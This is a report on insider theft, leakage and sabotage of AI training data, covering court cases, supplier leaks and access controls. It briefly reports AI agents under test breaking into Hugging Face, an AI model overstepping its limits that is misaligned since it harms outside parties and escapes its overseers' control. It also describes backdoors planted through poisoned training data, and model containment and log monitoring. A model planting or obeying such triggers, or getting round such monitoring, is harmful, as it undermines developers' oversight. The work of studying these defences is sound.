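# Tracing and deterring insider misuse of sensitive AI training data

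## What is sensitive training data, and what can an insider do with it?

Data used to train or test AI models is sensitive if leaking it would cause harm, because it is commercially valuable, hazardous or personal. AI companies cannot simply lock it away, since people have to write, clean, grade and read it. Many of these people work for contractors or suppliers, not the company building the model. Anyone with legitimate access is an insider, whichever firm pays them. For example, the data-labelling company Scale AI alleges that a manager copied more than 100 proprietary documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025).

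Companies have two broad ways to respond to insider misuse. They can limit which data each person can access, and they can make misuse traceable to a person or account (attribution), so that the risk of being caught discourages further misuse. How much either helps depends on what the data is and who wants it.

### What each stage of training uses

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, about four characters each in English. Training means running examples through the model and slightly adjusting the numbers to bring its output closer to the desired output.

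The order of the training stages is public. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which covers a fully open model with 16 billion parameters, lists pre-training, mid-training on curated science and reasoning text, an extension to longer documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes much the same sequence as the general pattern, and notes that open research projects have also made training data and recipes available to outsiders. Commercial labs, however, guard the content they feed into each stage.

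Pretraining uses by far the most text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, puts the total at more than 10 trillion tokens. They come from Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), the company's own crawler, partners' archives, private datasets and text that earlier OpenAI models generated. Anyone could collect much of this. Much less is public about the recipe, meaning how much of each source goes in (the mixture) and which documents the filters throw out. OpenAI gives the general kinds of filter, such as keyword rules and classifier models, but names none of its private datasets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes only a "proprietary mix". A rival with the recipe could skip a lot of expensive trial and error. The filter rules also matter for security, because someone who knows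 them exactly can tell what text would get through.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, often written by skilled people. For preference judgements, workers pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they picked. When a single judgement is too crude, experts write a grading rubric that lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each item earns. OpenAI says it worked with experienced professionals on data that represents real office work. Anthropic uses outside platforms to find workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

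This material is expensive. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers to produce it for the big labs, had reached $500 million in annualised revenue by September 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The article, about an attack on Mercor by outside hackers, ranks the labs' selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies above the datasets themselves, on the ground that a competitor can rebuild a dataset more easily than a method. This is a journalist's judgement, but it is plausible, since instructions to labellers record what the lab counts as a good answer. A dataset that targets a model's weaknesses, as the Instella-MoE fine-tuning data did, also reveals what those weaknesses are. One supplier often serves several competing labs, so an insider there may have access to the secrets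 of more than one.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks instead of copying answers. Each task takes place in an environment, such as a code repository with a bug or a mock website, and a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Building an environment takes skilled engineering, but a rival can reuse one unchanged. If graders or test questions leak, the test loses its value as a measurement even if nobody profits from the leak, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill.

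### Hazardous and personal data

Some data is dangerous no matter who has it. A company that wants a safety filter to recognise requests for weapons instructions has to collect examples of such requests, and sometimes of the answers. Its adversarial testers also accumulate prompts that got past the model's safeguards. Both collections would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Deleting the material doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone has to check that the deletion worked. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse risky biology questions, recommends removing the most hazardous class of content from pretraining data and having models refuse it to everyone except the researchers who verify the filtering.

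The case for treating data itself as hazardous is most developed in biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) collects the early evidence. When the developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, it did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks. The genome model Evo 2, whose developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells), performed poorly on tasks about human viruses. Researchers then trained Evo 2 further on human-virus sequences, and its predictions about these viruses improved. Leaving data out of training therefore protects against misuse only as long as people who would misuse the data can't get it.

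Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, which rank data by what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None; monitoring optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
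| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses likely to cause animal pandemics, such as host range | Accreditation of the user's identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as transmissibility | Approval of the use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Pre-screening |

More than 100 researchers have endorsed governing certain biological data the way institutions already handle sensitive health records, Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports. This is still a proposal, written for newly created scientific data and not for AI companies' internal files, and Bloomfield and colleagues offer the tiers as hypotheses. In ranking the data, they assume that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Some existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if that ability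 proves general, the tiers would need redrawing.

Personal data enters training sets mainly through user conversations. OpenAI may train on people's exchanges with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats and coding sessions where the user has allowed it, along with data from employees' own use of unreleased models. OpenAI says its filtering reduces personal information, so some may remain. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts to report that insiders read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal details.

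### Kinds of insider and kinds of misuse

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) attributes insider misconduct to personal grievance, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign power. It also recommends that companies prepare staff for coercion and manipulation by outsiders. The paper is about misuse of unreleased models, but the same motives apply to data. The following list includes them along with more common, mundane cases.

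- Careless insiders intend no harm but break rules for convenience. OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models, and several lost their jobs for having AI do the work, as Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports. The shortcut spoils data that is supposed to come from people. If the tool belongs to another company, it also sends the task there.
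- Departing insiders take files to the next job, sometimes in the belief that their own work belongs to them.
- Bribed or coerced insiders act for somebody else's money or under somebody else's threat.
- Ideological insiders act on conviction, for example that the material ought to be public. A whistleblower can look the same from the security team's side.
- State-directed insiders collect or sabotage for a government and may have its technical help.

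Delaney and colleagues note that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. Companies' current safeguards presumably work best against less sophisticated insiders.

The familiar misuse is taking data to a rival, but insiders can also sell it, publish it, or train their own model on it. Each of these involves making or keeping a copy for a purpose the company never allowed, and that copy, or a model trained on it, may later turn up as evidence. Insiders can also misuse personal records just by reading them. A contractor who looks up an acquaintance's conversations may not copy anything, in which case the only trace is in the access log.

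An insider can also tamper with training data by putting something into it. Delaney and colleagues list synthetic pretraining data, reinforcement-learning environments, evaluations and alignment data (the examples that teach a model how to behave) as possible targets. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme on such sabotage, which found that poisoned training data can give a model a hidden backdoor. The backdoor stays inactive during normal testing and activates when a particular trigger appears in the input. Defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that they have removed it. Controls on outgoing data do not stop tampering, but a record of who changed which file is useful for tracing it.

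### Why data is harder to hold than model weights

Discussions of AI security often centre on the theft of model weights. Weights are valuable, but they are big. Take a set of 50,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each, at about 4 bytes per token, and a model of 500 billion parameters at 2 bytes each:

50,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 200 million bytes, or 200 megabytes (MB)

500 billion × 2 bytes = 1 trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB)

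The model's weights are 5,000 times larger than the demonstrations. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the demonstrations take 16 seconds to send and the weights take about 22 hours. A company can use egress controls, which limit what data can leave a system and by which route, to cap outgoing traffic at a level that makes copying the weights slow and conspicuous without much disturbing ordinary work. The same cap would do little to slow or expose the copying of the demonstrations, which are about the size of a few minutes of video.

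The exception is the pretraining corpus, which takes up 40 TB if it has ten trillion tokens at 4 bytes each. That is forty times the size of the weights in the example. But the mixture proportions and filtering rules, which a rival would most want, might fit on a few pages. A grading rubric fits on one page, and an expert who has applied it for a month may know it by heart.

Training data is harder to protect than model weights partly because staff need to read it, and this matters as much as the difference in file size. A company can let staff use a model without giving them access to the weights file, but demonstrations and conversations are useful because people read and judge them, so the text has to appear on somebody's screen. The defender does have one advantage with data. Stolen weights work as soon as the thief has the hardware to run them, whereas stolen data yields a model only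 after somebody trains on it, which costs money and may leave evidence in the resulting model.

### Two tracing questions

After data leaks, an investigator may want to know whose copy it came from or whether a particular model was trained on it, and these questions require different evidence.

An investigator trying to find out whose copy leaked usually has all or part of the leaked file and a list of people who had access. If every recipient's copy carried a slightly different hidden mark (a recipient fingerprint), the file may identify whose copy it was. An investigator trying to find out whether a model trained on the data may have only a rival's model that answers questions, so the evidence has to come from the model's behaviour. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains why this is hard in court. When a former employee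 takes a customer list to a competitor, proving that the competitor used it is tricky but achievable. It is much less clear how anyone could show that one stolen file affected anything inside a frontier model.

A fingerprint can identify the account that a file came from without showing that any company trained on the file. Even when a model shows clear signs of having been trained on the data, there may be no evidence of who supplied it.

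Both inquiries end in probabilities and use three statistical terms. The first, the p-value, is the probability of a result at least as striking as the one observed if the suspicion is false. Suppose a company makes up 1,000 similar records, picks one at random and plants only that one, called a canary, in its dataset. A model that was not trained on the dataset has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking the canary as the most familiar of the 1,000 records. If a suspect model ranks it first, the p-value is 0.001. This is not the probability that the model was not trained on the dataset, because that also depends on how likely the theft was to begin with.

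A false positive is an innocent person, copy or model that a test flags. Even a strict test produces many of them if investigators apply it widely enough. A test with a cut-off of 0.01 will flag about ten of 1,000 innocent models.

The base rate is the share of a group that is misusing data. If 10 of 10,000 staff are misusing data, a test that catches nine guilty people in ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred will flag 9 guilty people and about 100 innocent ones. Only about one flag in twelve is right. Among 20 people who held a leaked file, one of whom leaked it, a flag from the same test is right about five times in six.

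## What insider cases have come to light at AI companies and their data suppliers?

Most public information about insider cases at AI companies comes from civil complaints, criminal charges and press reports, so it is mainly one side's version. The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best documented because prosecutors had to prove it to a jury.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most often used to train AI models) run efficiently. His job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the company's data-centre hardware, the software that runs it and the AI models it supports. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors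 say he copied them by an indirect route that helped him evade immediate detection.

The indictment alleged that he took more than 500 files. A later one alleged more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The government classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They covered Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He took plans for the hardware and software used to train models, not the data the models learn from.

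While he was making the uploads, he became involved with two other companies. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He spent nearly five months in China from October 2022 and joined meetings to raise money for the start-up. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large AI training jobs. He did not tell Google about either company.

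Google logged transfers to outside storage services, limited network access from China, and ran a system that raised an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies, but he did not mention the 500 earlier files.

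According to the US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, prosecutors presented evidence at trial that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

Google found the main theft only because of Ding's activity outside its network. On 29 December it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing a month earlier as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, reviewed his past network activity and discovered the uploads of 2022 and 2023, 19 months after the first one. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

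The logs that exposed him already existed on 8 December, when Google had a specific reason to suspect him. The automatic control had worked, but nobody appears to have checked the logs far enough back. A company that catches someone making one unauthorised copy would do well to check for earlier ones before accepting a signed assurance.

Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents were not legally trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 staff and contractors could open many of the files, and that the confidentiality labels were incoherent. Prosecutors had said in the indictment that only staff who needed the trade secrets for their work could open them. On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending the theft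 to benefit a foreign government, or knowing that it would.

Only the theft convictions still stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. He found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He then sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

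The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme that had funded it and three related companies. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets.

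### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accuses one of its earliest engineers of copying confidential files days before he resigned to join OpenAI. Xuechen Li started in February 2024, helped to develop and train the company's Grok model, and could reach components across all of its technology. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company alleges that he copied files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025 and took steps to hide it. He resigned on 28 July. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate that he had returned all company material.

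xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software designed to detect and prevent such transfers. This was far quicker than at Google, 17 days against 19 months. It was still too late to stop the copy, and Li had already left. He was due to start at OpenAI eight days later, though OpenAI later withdrew the offer, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

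According to the complaint, Li admitted taking the files, both in meetings and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. He also agreed to let investigators search his devices and accounts. But xAI says that he changed the password to the account holding the files on the day it confronted him, that he did not hand over the new password, and that his lawyer said Li no longer remembered it. xAI could tell from the logs that files had left the company, but it needed Li's cooperation to find out what happened to them afterwards.

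Exactly what he took is less clear. xAI lists training data among its trade secrets, along with model weights and tuning methods, but it describes the stolen material broadly as "cutting-edge AI technologies". Press reports describe it as the company's entire code base. The code for a training run can contain the data mixture and filtering rules, so a theft of code may expose some of the most valuable facts about the data, even though code is not strictly training data.

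The accusations against Li remain unproven. In September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) placed temporary restrictions on him and granted xAI an early exchange of evidence. His lawyer had accepted that there would be some order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). There appears to be no later public ruling on xAI's claims against Li. In June 2026, a judge permanently dismissed a separate suit by xAI against OpenAI, according to The Jakarta Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

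### Sabotage and a hidden recorder

At least one case involves alleged sabotage rather than copied files. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and said he had maliciously interfered with the training of a model in a research project. It denied online rumours that the sabotage had affected 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. That November it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, then about $1.1 million. It is not clear from public accounts how the company identified him.

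The case shows that even a junior insider may be able to damage a training run without stealing anything. To prevent the damage, ByteDance would have needed to restrict who could change the training code.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a former engineer on OpenAI's product team over a secret recording device in a conference room used by executives. A court ordered him to stay in custody before trial after prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. This argument does not by itself show that he was working for a government, and he has not been convicted.

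If the charge is true, the target was conversation rather than stored data. Executives may well discuss training plans or a supplier's work, and software that monitors file transfers would record nothing unusual. Companies that discuss sensitive data in meetings therefore also need to consider whether the rooms they use are secure.

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI belongs at the edge of this group, since it concerns hardware files and not the material used to train models.

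### Cases at data suppliers

In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor, a competitor that sells training data to the same labs. Eugene Ling managed customer relationships at Scale before he moved to Mercor. Scale alleges that he copied more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive and, before leaving, tried to win one of Scale's largest customers for Mercor. Mercor said that Ling still had old files in a personal drive, but that it had never accessed them and had offered to have him destroy them.

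The documents at issue are mainly about customers and strategy. They could help a rival sell its services even if they contained no demonstrations or grading rubrics. Scale's allegations and Mercor's denial that it used the files are both only claims.

A few months earlier, Scale had exposed its clients' material by leaving Google Docs open to the public. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that journalists could open 85 of the documents, which contained thousands of pages about projects for Google, Meta and xAI. Some were marked confidential. The documents included instructions for the people producing and judging training data, and other files exposed contractors' personal details. Scale said it would investigate and stop staff from sharing documents publicly from its systems.

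Public links make it easy to send instructions to a large and changing workforce, but they remove most of the protection that tracing gives a company. If anyone with a link can read a document without signing in, the owner has no list of named readers to investigate. A contractor who passed the link to a rival would look much like one who only opened it for work.

Surge AI, another data supplier, made a similar mistake. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Surge had left open a spreadsheet about work on Anthropic's models, which listed websites that contractors could and could not use. A competitor can learn from such a list, within minutes, which sources a lab wants to use and which it avoids. Surge closed access after the journalists asked about it.

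The breach at Mercor in spring 2026 was an attack by outsiders, not insider misuse. Mercor linked it to a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to different AI models. Meta paused its data work with Mercor while the possible damage was investigated. Because Mercor serves several leading labs, a single breach could expose the training methods of competing companies.

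A lab may restrict a project to a few dozen of its own employees, then send the instructions to a supplier where many more people can see them. The lab may not know who those people are or have access to the supplier's logs. The supplier's controls then determine how well the project is protected, however strict the lab's own controls are.

### What insiders took and how companies found out

The table leaves out Apple's suit, which concerns hardware.

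| Case | Material or activity | How it came to light | Type of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Chip designs, data-centre systems and software | An alert caught a late upload; news of an investor pitch led to the main theft | Criminal conviction for theft, under appeal |
| Li, xAI | Source code, according to press reports | Routine review of security logs | Civil allegations and a reported criminal investigation |
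| ByteDance intern | Alleged sabotage of model training | Unclear | Dismissal and civil allegations |
| OpenAI engineer | Alleged recording in a conference room | Unclear | Criminal charge |
| Ling, Scale AI | Customer and strategy documents | Unclear | Civil allegations |
| Scale AI documents | Instructions for clients' training projects | Journalists | Exposure by the company |
| Surge AI spreadsheet | Permitted and forbidden websites for data work | Journalists | Exposure by the company |
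| Mercor breach | Labs' training data and methods at risk | Unclear | Outside attack |

None of the five cases against a particular insider clearly involved copying training data. Li's case comes closest, because a code base can contain training data. The three cases that most directly concern training data or the methods for making it are the two sets of open documents and the Mercor breach. All three happened at suppliers, and none required a dishonest employee.

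These cases suggest that labs should worry about ordinary carelessness at suppliers at least as much as about spies on their own staff, though there are too few cases to be sure. Even so, closing a public link takes little effort and helps against careless people, dishonest ones and outsiders.

Routine controls clearly caught one of the five alleged insiders, Li. Google's monitoring also detected Ding's last uploads, but his earlier and much larger theft came to light only after news of his pitch in Beijing. For the other three alleged insiders, it is unclear whether a control, a colleague or chance came first, so it would be wrong to count their cases as failures of monitoring. Journalists found both sets of open documents.

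In the two cases with detailed timelines, logs were more useful for reconstructing events than for preventing them. xAI's logs revealed the copying after Li had left, and Google's showed a year of uploads once someone searched them. Both companies had obtained signed assurances from the person involved, which prosecutors in the Google case and xAI in its own case say were false. Such assurances may help in court, but they are poor evidence that no copy exists.

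No one has publicly shown in any of these cases that the stolen material was used to train a rival model. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and prosecutors could win the theft convictions without proving that the documents had been used in a finished product. In the xAI litigation, the judge found no factual allegations that the former employees had used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI.

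The law firm Beck Reed Riden uses older software disputes as a guide to proving that stolen data was used, though it calls them an imperfect one. In one 2019 case, WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive and its head of hardware of copying source code and founding a rival. Investigators can compare two pieces of source code line by line if a court lets them see both, but they cannot compare a dataset that way with the billions of numbers in a model trained on it.

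### What the public cases leave out

Each of these cases had to be discovered and then made public. Some kinds of misuse are more likely than others to be discovered, and some are more likely to be made public once discovered, so the cases are a poor guide to what insiders usually do.

Known cases can overstate how often insiders misuse data by uploading files, because someone who knows a grading rubric by heart can pass it on without copying it. As an invented example, suppose that in one year 20 insiders upload files to personal accounts and another 20 pass on what they remember. If companies discover 90 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, they will find 18 uploaders and one person who relied on memory. Uploads will then make up 95 per cent of the known cases but only half of all cases.

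For the same reason, the lack of a clear case of an employee stealing training data is weak evidence that it seldom happens. Such thefts may be rare, but they may also be too small to notice, or hard to prove once the data has been used to train a model. Stolen chip designs and source code, by contrast, remain recognisable when an investigator finds them on someone's computer.

The second filter depends on what companies and prosecutors want. A company can sue to recover files and warn other staff, but its customers may then learn that it lost control of their information. A data supplier whose business depends on the trust of competing labs has a strong reason to settle quietly. Companies can also end a matter by firing the person involved, as OpenAI did with researchers it accused of leaking and with an employee over bets on a prediction market. Outsiders may then learn little or nothing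 about what happened.

These cases also can't be used to estimate how many insiders steal data, because nobody knows how many thefts went undiscovered or how many people had the opportunity. The delays before discovery are biased toward shorter ones, since a theft that has gone unnoticed for five years cannot yet appear in the list. Ding's 19 months may therefore be less unusual than it looks.

The public cases are equally weak evidence about which employees are risky. Ding and Li are both Chinese nationals, but two people are too few to support a conclusion about nationality, particularly when US authorities prioritize suspected transfers to China. A company that watched only its Chinese staff would find more cases among them because it was looking there, and would miss any misuse by other employees.

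## How can access to training data be limited for staff and contractors?

A company limits access to training data mainly by reducing the number of people who can open it and the number of ways to take a copy out. Suppose a lab wants a model to refuse dangerous questions about viruses but still help ordinary biologists. It orders 20,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer and a grading rubric. Biologists at a supplier write them, a small team at the lab cleans them, and a training job reads them.

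### One dataset from creation to training run

The lab first classifies the data by the harm its loss would cause. Most of the questions could come from a textbook and would interest only a competitor. The answers that show what a dangerous reply looks like are hazardous whoever has them, so they get a stricter label and fewer people may open them. Every copy and extract has to carry the same label, because a spreadsheet of the 200 worst answers is as dangerous as the original file and easier to lose. Labels also have to make sense to staff, and Ding's lawyers said Google's labels did not.

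Access can also be limited by project, which is called compartmentalization. People can open only the examples for projects they work on, so a biologist on the virus project can open its examples but an engineer on the coding project cannot. Nobody has access by default. When someone tries to open a file, the storage system checks who they are, whether they belong to the project and whether their permission has expired.

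Expiring permissions are useful because people who change teams rarely ask to lose access. Security engineers call permanent permission a standing privilege. If 60 people work on the project during a year, each for three months, expiring permissions leave about 15 people with access at any time, while permanent ones leave all 60 with access by the end of the year. The risk of theft falls by less than the number of people with access, because someone who plans to steal 20,000 examples can copy them in seconds on the first day.

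Many researchers need facts about the data more than the data itself. They may want to know how many examples are duplicates, or whether training on the data makes a model refuse too often. For this work, the lab can keep the dataset in a closed environment. Researchers write their code using made-up examples in the same format, then submit it to run on the real data. A checker (a person or a program) inspects the results before releasing them, and can release a table of error rates but not one that quotes the answers. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patients' medical records, works this way.

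The arrangement is less useful when somebody has to read the text. Researchers find many faults in training data by looking at examples, and summary statistics won't reveal a fault that nobody thought to count. The lab can let researchers view a few examples at a time inside the environment and block downloads. Trained models can memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them, so a checker has to review a model more carefully than a table of averages before releasing it.

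Sometimes there is a good reason to send a full copy of the data outside the organization, for example to let another company test it. Usually a second person must approve the transfer after seeing the files, the destination, the reason and the recipient's deletion deadline. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice or a careless approver. If each of two people independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are is 1 in 4 million. Carelessness is a much bigger worry, since someone who approves 40 requests a day and has never refused one adds little security.

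Egress controls enforce these decisions by letting the closed environment send data only to approved destinations, so a transfer to a personal drive fails. This works only if the files never reach an ordinary laptop, where staff have email, shared documents and AI assistants. A one-page rubric sent through any of these looks much like other work traffic.

A training job reads the data through its own account, so the engineer who launches it needs permission to start the job but not to open the files. Large runs also leave temporary copies of the data on many machines, and the lab has to find and delete those copies.

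When someone leaves, the company should remove their access immediately, including any accounts they hold at suppliers. But they may already have taken material by then, as Ding had and, if xAI is right, Li had. Expiring permissions help more in such cases, because an employee who finished with a dataset in March can no longer open it in July.

### How much a smaller group helps

A simple model shows why the number of people matters. Suppose n people each have a probability q of misusing data in a given year, and they act independently. The chance that one person does not misuse it is 1 − q, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore:

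1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000:

2,000 people: 1 − 0.9995^2,000 ≈ 63%

50 people: 1 − 0.9995^50 ≈ 2.5%

Risk also builds up over time. Over five years, the group of 50 has about a 12% chance of at least one misuse.

Nobody knows the true value of q at AI companies, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Yearly probability per person (q) | Chance of misuse, 2,000 people | Chance of misuse, 50 people |
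|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.0005 | 63% | 2.5% |
| 0.005 | Over 99.9% | 22% |

The smaller group is safer in every row, which is reason enough to remove access that nobody uses. But a company can't tell whether 50 people is few enough without knowing q.

Some people are also riskier than others, and those who keep access may have the most to sell. If the 50 people with access are senior researchers whom rivals are trying to hire, and each is ten times as likely to misuse the data as the average employee, the chance of a misuse is 22% instead of 2.5%.

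People also do not act independently. Layoffs can anger a whole department, and a recruiter who wins over one engineer may ask to meet the others. In an extreme case, the 2,000 people form 40 teams of 50, and the members of each team either all steal or all stay honest. The average is still one thief a year, but the yearly chance of any theft falls to 2%, and a theft then involves 50 people.

System administrators are the biggest weakness in limiting access by project, because they run the storage, the backups and often the software that grants permissions. If a project has 50 members and 30 administrators, 80 people can reach its data, and the same 30 administrators can probably reach every other project's data. Edward Snowden's leak from the US National Security Agency and the CIA's "Vault 7" loss both involved people with administrator rights. A company can require a second person to approve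 administrators' riskier actions and give the decryption keys to a different team.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators, in confidence, roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access to internal models. A similar count for each sensitive dataset would at least give the number of people who can access it.

### What AI companies do

OpenAI compartmentalizes its work through "information tenting", which lets employees work on a project, or discuss it, only once the company has cleared them for it. Most of what is public about tenting comes from a single Financial Times report of July 2025, based on unnamed people close to the company, so the many articles that repeat it are not independent evidence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes limits on sharing code, data and even conversations between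 teams. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, only cleared staff could talk about it in shared office space. OpenAI also kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers, controlled access to some areas with fingerprint scanners, and blocked unapproved connections to outside networks.

Some staff found the compartments too coarse. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. When access covers a whole project, someone who needs one test result must either see all of it or do without. OpenAI later began clearing more people for just the parts they needed, according to SiliconANGLE. This is more work to administer, but it lets people do their jobs without seeing everything else. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated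 some teams and slowed collaboration. It also mentions concern about xenophobia in high-trust roles, since many of Silicon Valley's technical staff are of Asian descent. None of these accounts gives figures for how many people lost access or how much work slowed down.

OpenAI reportedly tightened its rules faster after DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, released a strong model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Tenting does not prevent distillation, because anyone who can use the public product can collect its answers. OpenAI said the measures were not a response to a specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

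OpenAI made further changes after AI agents that it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. It reduced standing privileges in its research environments, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and expanded its security logs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Reducing standing privileges also limits what a dishonest employee can reach.

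OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's containment rules. Its most capable models now train without live internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also monitors all internal uses of models that involve tools. Training offline closes one route for an insider to send data out, and monitoring may catch an employee who has an AI agent do the copying. But the rules are meant to contain models, so any protection against misuse by staff is a side effect.

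In a statement on its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval, and that it will continuously oversee everyone who has access.

Anthropic has published a more detailed plan, a non-binding list from October 2024 that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page. It includes several clearance levels, data classification, separate permissions for each role, and compartments for sensitive material such as training techniques. The company planned stricter controls for model weights, including temporary access and approval by more than one person. The list includes these stricter controls only for weights, but they would also suit a hazardous or expensive dataset.

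Anthropic says publicly that it does not expect to stop some insiders. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders under a state's control from the threats covered by ASL-3, the security standard for its more capable models. Before that, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Delaney and colleagues note that the company's February 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders out of scope.

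In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. This would help detect misuse but would not reduce anyone's access. The policy also recommends to the whole industry that, by the time AI can automate AI research, even the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, should get no significant help towards causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require strong compartmentalization, controls or monitoring, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone.

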